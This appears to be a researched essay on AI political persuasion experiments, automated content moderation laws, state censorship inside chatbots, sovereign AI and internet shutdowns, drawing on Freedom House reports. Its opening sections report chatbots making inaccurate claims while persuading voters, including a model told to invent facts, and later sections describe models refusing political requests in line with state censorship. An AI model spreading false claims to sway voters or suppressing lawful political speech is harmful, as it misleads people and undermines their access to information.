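In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average across conditions, the conversations moved opinion 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective model, training and instructions could move opinion 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word AI-written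 message, depending on the model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point. Packing the conversation with factual claims did work, but the claims became less accurate as their number grew. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, against 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to be why people were persuaded, though. Instructing another model to make things up produced more false claims but no significant gain in persuasion. It seems more likely that a model runs out of true claims when it has to produce a great many.

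In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election, and ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Three rounds of messages raised support for the bot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of this persisted a month later. In all three countries, bots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every bot to stick to facts.

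In the paper's Canadian experiment, people who talked to the pro-Carney bot were 8.4 points more likely to say they would vote for Mark Carney than those who talked to the bot for his rival, Pierre Poilievre. That is the gap between two groups pushed in opposite directions. Compared with their own earlier answers, people in the pro-Carney group moved 5 points towards him. In the United States, the shifts measured the same way were 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. Perhaps Americans had firmer opinions of their candidates. This would fit the results of a further experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effects reached double digits on a subject most people had thought about less.

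In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbots against professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, so it seems to have won by writing more. Participants could barely tell which claims were false.

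The same researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A 1.9-point shift is impressive so long after one conversation, but it is much smaller than the figures in the headlines.

### From a conversation to a vote

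If one voter in twenty had a full conversation with a candidate's bot, and it worked as well as the pro-Harris one did, the candidate would gain about a tenth of a percentage point across the electorate. A third of that gain would be left after a month if vote intentions faded as fast as candidate preferences did in the experiment. This could still decide an extremely close race if the other side did nothing, but a rival with an equally good bot and an equally large audience would cancel most of it.

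One in twenty may be too high for a real campaign. The researchers paid their participants, who knew that the bot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In the British experiment, people stayed for nine minutes on average when they could have left after two exchanges, so they evidently didn't mind the conversation, but they had already agreed to take a paid survey. Without payment, the people most willing to spend nine minutes with a candidate's chatbot are probably that candidate's supporters, whose preferences had the least room to move. A campaign might still benefit from talking to them, since the American bots led supporters of their own candidate to say they were somewhat more likely to vote.

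Other messages can also make AI less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. The corrections were 28 percent less persuasive when people first saw a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. People in a real campaign hear months of counterargument rather than one short warning.

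A change of opinion also doesn't reliably lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 people, found that chatbots could get them to sign real petitions and give money to charity, but the effects on behaviour had no detectable correlation with the effects on attitudes. Nobody can therefore convert a 9-point shift on a policy question into votes at a fixed rate, and Lin and colleagues measured vote choice by what people said they would do.

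The best argument for taking the laboratory results seriously is that voters may not need to seek out a campaign's bot. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, as Hackenburg and colleagues pointed out in the 2026 paper. If one of those chatbots favoured a candidate, reaching voters would no longer be the main obstacle to persuading them, and rival campaigns would have no comparable way to reply. Whoever controlled the model would hold that power, which is a different danger from the large volume of cheap fakes that Freedom House described in 2023.

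### Which forecasts gained support

Evidence from South Asia and Ghana suggests that Freedom House was right to forecast that progovernment commentators would rely more on AI, though nobody has measured how fast their use of it grew. The evidence is stronger for its forecast that older methods would survive alongside AI. Vesteinsson and Baker described paid influencers, hired through an opaque network of public relations firms, as integral to shaping opinion in the Philippines. In South Africa, a party paid influencers to spread the unfounded claim that the 2024 election had been stolen.

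An experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues gave some support to the warning about open-source models. They took a small open-source model and added a system that picked the reply likely to be most persuasive. The model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model from August 2024. A propagandist could do the same without any company's permission, but the experiment does not show that any propagandist has.

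Only the forecast of deepening impact still lacks evidence from outside the laboratory. American voters saw far more AI-generated advertising in 2026 than in 2024, and chatbots could change people's minds in conversation. But the ads were not conversations, so the chatbot finding does not show that they persuaded voters. No study has traced a change in an election result to either the ads or chatbots.

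## State control of AI and online speech since 2023

A government can control a chatbot by giving orders to the company that built it. Funk and colleagues described early attempts at this in the half of their 2023 essay that drew less attention. They also described an older practice, in which governments make social media platforms use software to delete posts.

### Automated moderation by law

Funk and colleagues wrote that governments in at least 22 of the 70 countries required social media companies to use automated content moderation, meaning software that finds and removes posts. Freedom House counted governments that required this openly as well as those that set deadlines for removing banned material that were too short to meet without it.

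The web version of the report now gives two totals, 21 countries in its key findings and 22 in the body of the essay. The key findings in Freedom House's PDF edition also give 22. The web page's only correction notice is about Synthesia, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The difference of one country matters less than how the laws are described. The key findings refer to laws that "mandate or incentivize" machine learning, which Freedom House's press release shortened to "mandate". Anyone who read only the press release would think that 22 governments had ordered companies to use machine learning.

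Indian law shows how an order to delete one item can lead to constant scanning. Under the IT Rules of 2021, a platform must remove unlawful material after a court or government agency notifies it. Until February 2026, it had 36 hours to do so. In early 2023 the authorities ordered YouTube and Twitter to restrict access in India to a BBC documentary about communal violence in Gujarat while Narendra Modi was the state's chief minister. An employee can take down one video in minutes, but users can upload copies faster than employees can find them. The practical solution is software that compares each new upload with the banned film and removes matches. Officials then don't have to send further orders, and users whose posts disappear may blame the platform. Funk and colleagues argued that automation hides the state's role in this way and so makes censorship less politically damaging for governments.

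They wrote that the rules "require" such scanning, but under the text on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, large platforms "shall endeavour" to use automated tools to find depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and material "exactly identical" to something they have already removed. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*, the tools must also be proportionate to users' interests in free speech and privacy, and people must oversee them. A critic's video with a few clips from the documentary would not be identical to it. The rule therefore required less than the essay suggests, though a nervous company could easily delete more than it had to.

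In Vietnam, regulations from August 2022 let the Ministry of Public Security block any platform that fails to remove "toxic" content within one day of a notice. Companies will delete anything doubtful because the deadline is short, the category is vague and they could lose access to the whole national market. They need software to handle that volume, so the regulations pushed them toward automation indirectly. Vietnamese officials later explicitly told companies to use AI.

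Freedom House counted 22 countries whose laws press platforms to automate removals. That total does not show how much lawful speech the platforms removed, how often software made the decision, or how much they would have automated anyway, since large platforms use such systems worldwide. Some of the rules may have had little effect. Nigeria introduced a 48-hour deadline in October 2022, but Funk and colleagues could not determine how far the authorities had enforced it after a new president took office in 2023. Freedom House's main essays for 2025 and 2026 do not update the count, so they do not show whether the practice has spread.

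### Rules against fakes

India, at least, has become stricter about online speech. Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, presented amendments made in October 2025 as safeguards that would make removals "transparent, proportionate and accountable". Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) criticised the October changes for formalising Sahyog, a government portal through which many agencies and state governments can send takedown notices with little transparency.

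In February 2026 the government cut the 36-hour deadline to three hours. The change focused specifically on deepfakes and AI impersonation, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026), and the same amendments made labels on AI-generated material compulsory. But the deadline applies to all flagged unlawful content, as Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) explains. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, argued in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026) that such short timelines "eliminate any meaningful human review" and force platforms towards automation. That seems right, because a lawyer can watch a documentary, read the order and decide whether to contest it in 36 hours,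 but hardly anyone will do so in three, perhaps in the middle of the night. Worry about AI fakes therefore helped to justify a rule that pushes platforms to use more AI against all kinds of speech.

Voters can disbelieve a politician who falsely calls a recording fake, but a case in Mexico is more troubling because it ended in arrests. The state of San Luis Potosí made it a crime to use AI to imitate a person's image or voice without permission, or to deliberately spread AI-generated disinformation. In May 2026 the authorities detained two online journalists under this law, even though it has an exception for journalism. Vesteinsson (2026) writes in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, the main essay of that year's Freedom on the Net, that they were apparently detained for reporting on a video in which a local gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated,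 and Vesteinsson does not say whether he was right.

Other rules described in the 2026 edition worried Vesteinsson less. Britain extended a law against nonconsensual sexual images to cover AI tools, and Australia applied age checks to "AI companions", chatbots that simulate a friend or partner. Overall, he judged that narrow laws were addressing real problems but that some governments had abused them.

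### Censorship inside chatbots

Funk and colleagues thought chatbots could either widen or restrict access to information. Developers train them on data from the global internet, including material that authoritarian governments suppress, so someone who can't open a banned news site might get the same facts from a chatbot. But a government that controls the training data or the company can use the chatbot to censor. Omissions from a chatbot's fluent answer can be harder to notice than a blocked website, which shows an error message.

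China moved early to control AI chatbots. In February 2023 its regulators ordered the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT out of their services. Apple also removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese store. Domestic chatbots had to respect "core socialist values" and exclude content the Communist Party considers undesirable. Freedom House expected other governments to follow.

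In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from American and Chinese developers and the open-weight community, which releases models that anyone can download. Overall refusal rates were a poor guide to state control, because the gap between countries depended on which models were included, and a model that refuses a lot may just be cautious. The researchers therefore set the same political request in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, changing nothing else. In another experiment, they varied whether a request would help people organise and whether it supported or opposed the government.

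Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They were also less likely to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the proposed action was peaceful and supported the government. A desire to protect officials from criticism would not fully explain this pattern, which matches what King and colleagues found in 2013. Chinese censors concentrated on posts that could bring people together and often left harsh criticism alone. The models were less selective and also refused some criticism unrelated to organising. They tended to deflect questions in Chinese instead of refusing outright. The strictest models were not the hardest to trick.

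This is good evidence of limits specific to China, but it doesn't prove that regulators caused them. A model's country of origin also affects its training data and its developer's own choices, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these influences.

The difference between Chinese and other settings also appeared in open-weight models. This matters to people outside China because a restriction in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, remains when people download the model in countries with no such censorship, whereas a filter on a company's own servers affects only that company's service. The experiments could not show whether a given refusal came from the weights or from a server filter.

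Slanted answers are harder to measure than refusals. Funk and colleagues reported that Chinese chatbots had repeated Communist Party claims about Taiwan, but gave no figures. Liu and colleagues cite Waight and colleagues (2026), who found material from state-controlled outlets in training data and showed that training on such material can make a model's output more favorable to the leaders those outlets promote. A government could influence a foreign chatbot this way without giving anyone an order.

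*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how a range of models answer questions about political figures, found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often when asked in Russian. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about those from other regions. The researchers warned that not every refusal is censorship, because they sometimes counted a model as refusing when it said it did not know the person. Two American models, Claude and GPT, refused most often when asked in Chinese, presumably for reasons unrelated to the Chinese government's rules.

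The evidence on Vietnam covers its rules but not their results. In 2023 Funk and colleagues could report only that officials had warned citizens against ChatGPT. Two years later Vesteinsson and Baker wrote that Vietnam's AI governance framework, like China's, required chatbots to follow the party line on sensitive topics, but they did not describe a test of any Vietnamese model.

Vietnam is one more government doing what Freedom House predicted, and Russia may be another. Freedom House could have counted any others, because the checklist in its *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* includes a question on whether laws make generative AI systems restrict content. But neither the 2025 nor the 2026 main essay gives a total. The 2026 essay has one sentence on the subject, which notes continued concern that AI models can reinforce censorship by regimes like Russia's and China's.

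### Sovereign AI

The 2025 edition paid more attention to "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing that a government keeps under national control. Many democracies want this too, for economic and security reasons. Brazil announced a $4 billion plan in July 2024, and India is backing research into open models that can cope with its many languages. Vesteinsson and Baker worried more about governments that already censor the internet:

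- Thailand heavily censors criticism of the monarchy. In early 2025 a government agency there released Pathumma LLM, a model trained to "understand Thai context and culture".
- Russia and Belarus launched a joint plan in June 2025 for AI based on "fundamental and traditional values", the same justification they give for restricting access to foreign websites.
- Iran announced a national AI platform in March 2025. A senior scientist on the project said its designers meant it to work even if the country were cut off from the global internet.

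These are plans and product launches, and Vesteinsson and Baker wrote mostly about what such systems "may" or "could" do. They reported no test in which Pathumma refused a question about the king. The Iranian platform comes closest to their fear of a national internet isolated from the rest of the world, since the government did cut the country off less than a year later, but Vesteinsson's account of that shutdown does not mention the platform. Many of these projects are also only partly sovereign, because they depend on chips or cloud services from American or Chinese companies.

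Vesteinsson and Baker raised concerns about surveillance in the United Arab Emirates, which announced a huge AI infrastructure project with the United States in May 2025. American officials had scrutinised G42, the leading Emirati AI company, over its apparent ties to surveillance and spyware firms. The concern is about what the new computing power might allow, and it is reasonable because the Emirati government has long spied on human rights defenders. The surveillance already under way in Russia sounds more ordinary. In spring 2026 the research group RKS Global found that many mainstream Russian online services were checking whether users were on virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get round blocks, but Vesteinsson did not suggest that this involved AI.

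### Blocking and shutdowns

Funk and colleagues expected blunt censorship to persist because automated filters struggle when a crisis produces a surge of unfamiliar posts. During the Iranian protests of 2022, demonstrators overwhelmed one of the world's most advanced censorship systems, and the authorities cut off the internet.

In the 2024 edition, Funk and colleagues looked at the 41 countries that held or prepared for national elections during the report's coverage period. In 25 of them, governments blocked websites with political, social or religious content, restricted social media platforms, or shut down the internet. Website blocking was the most common method and shutdowns the least common, probably because shutdowns also anger people who have no interest in politics. Pakistan's military responded to Imran Khan's AI-generated speeches with older censorship methods, restricting mobile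 connections on election day and blocking X after his party used the platform to allege vote-rigging. The opposition in Belarus created an AI-generated candidate, Yas Gaspadar, because nobody could arrest him.

Blocking has become more discreet, though not necessarily through AI. From the summer of 2024, people in Pakistan noticed WhatsApp messages vanishing, which the government blamed on faulty undersea cables and VPNs. Researchers traced the disruption to censorship equipment from a Chinese firm that helps maintain China's national internet controls, according to Freedom House's *As Authoritarians Invest in Online Censorship, Democracies Must Meet the Challenge* (2025). The firm reportedly also had clients in Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and Myanmar.

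In January 2026 the Iranian authorities killed thousands of people while suppressing nationwide protests, and imposed a near-total internet shutdown for 20 days. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, the Iranian authorities cut most of the population off from the internet again, for about 88 days. Vesteinsson called this the longest nationwide shutdown in the survey's 16 years. By May telecom companies were selling "Internet Pro", a connection to the global internet at five times the usual price, to customers who agreed to surveillance.

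In 2023 Funk and colleagues suggested that AI moderation could ease the "digital dictator's dilemma", the choice between tolerating dissent online and angering the public by suppressing it. Iran's rulers instead made shutdowns less damaging to themselves by selling internet access to the people whose anger or business mattered most to them. Russia similarly requires internet providers to keep a list of approved services running during shutdowns. But Bangladesh, whose former government often cut connections during protests, had its first year without a shutdown since 2016.

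### Why the editions are not one series

Editions of the survey are harder to compare because Freedom House changed how it made them. According to Freedom House, the US State Department terminated its grant for the survey on 4 March 2025 as part of the Trump administration's freeze on foreign aid. Iyer and Hendrix (2025), in *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*, reported that Freedom House then had to end its longstanding contracts with researchers. Funding from Google, the Dutch foreign ministry and others kept the project going. Proton, which also funded the 2025 edition, sells a VPN and so has a commercial interest in the anti-censorship tools that Freedom House wants governments to support.

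Freedom House's own staff researched and scored all 72 countries in 2025, replacing the outside researchers and regional meetings of earlier years, and wrote summaries instead of full country reports. They consulted outside experts on the scores for most countries and on the summaries for a smaller group. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, described a similar arrangement for the 2026 edition, which paused coverage of 34 countries and assessed only 38. Vesteinsson said in Hendrix (2026), *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*, that those 38 have about 71 percent of the world's internet users, compared with 89 percent for the countries in the 2025 edition.

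Conditions worsened in 28 of 72 countries (39 percent) in 2025 and in 16 of 38 (42 percent) in 2026. The two percentages aren't comparable, because Freedom House chose the 38 to cover a range of regions, regimes and types of control, not to represent the other 34. For the same reason, its finding that 10 of the 38 had proposed or passed age-check laws for social media can't be extrapolated to all 72. Comparing one country's scores from year to year is safer, though a change of scorers could still move its score by a point or two.

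The loss of local researchers probably makes the later editions weakest on the less visible forms of control that the 2023 essay warned about. Network monitors abroad can detect a national shutdown within minutes, but someone who reads Vietnamese regulations or tests a Thai chatbot in Thai is much harder to replace.
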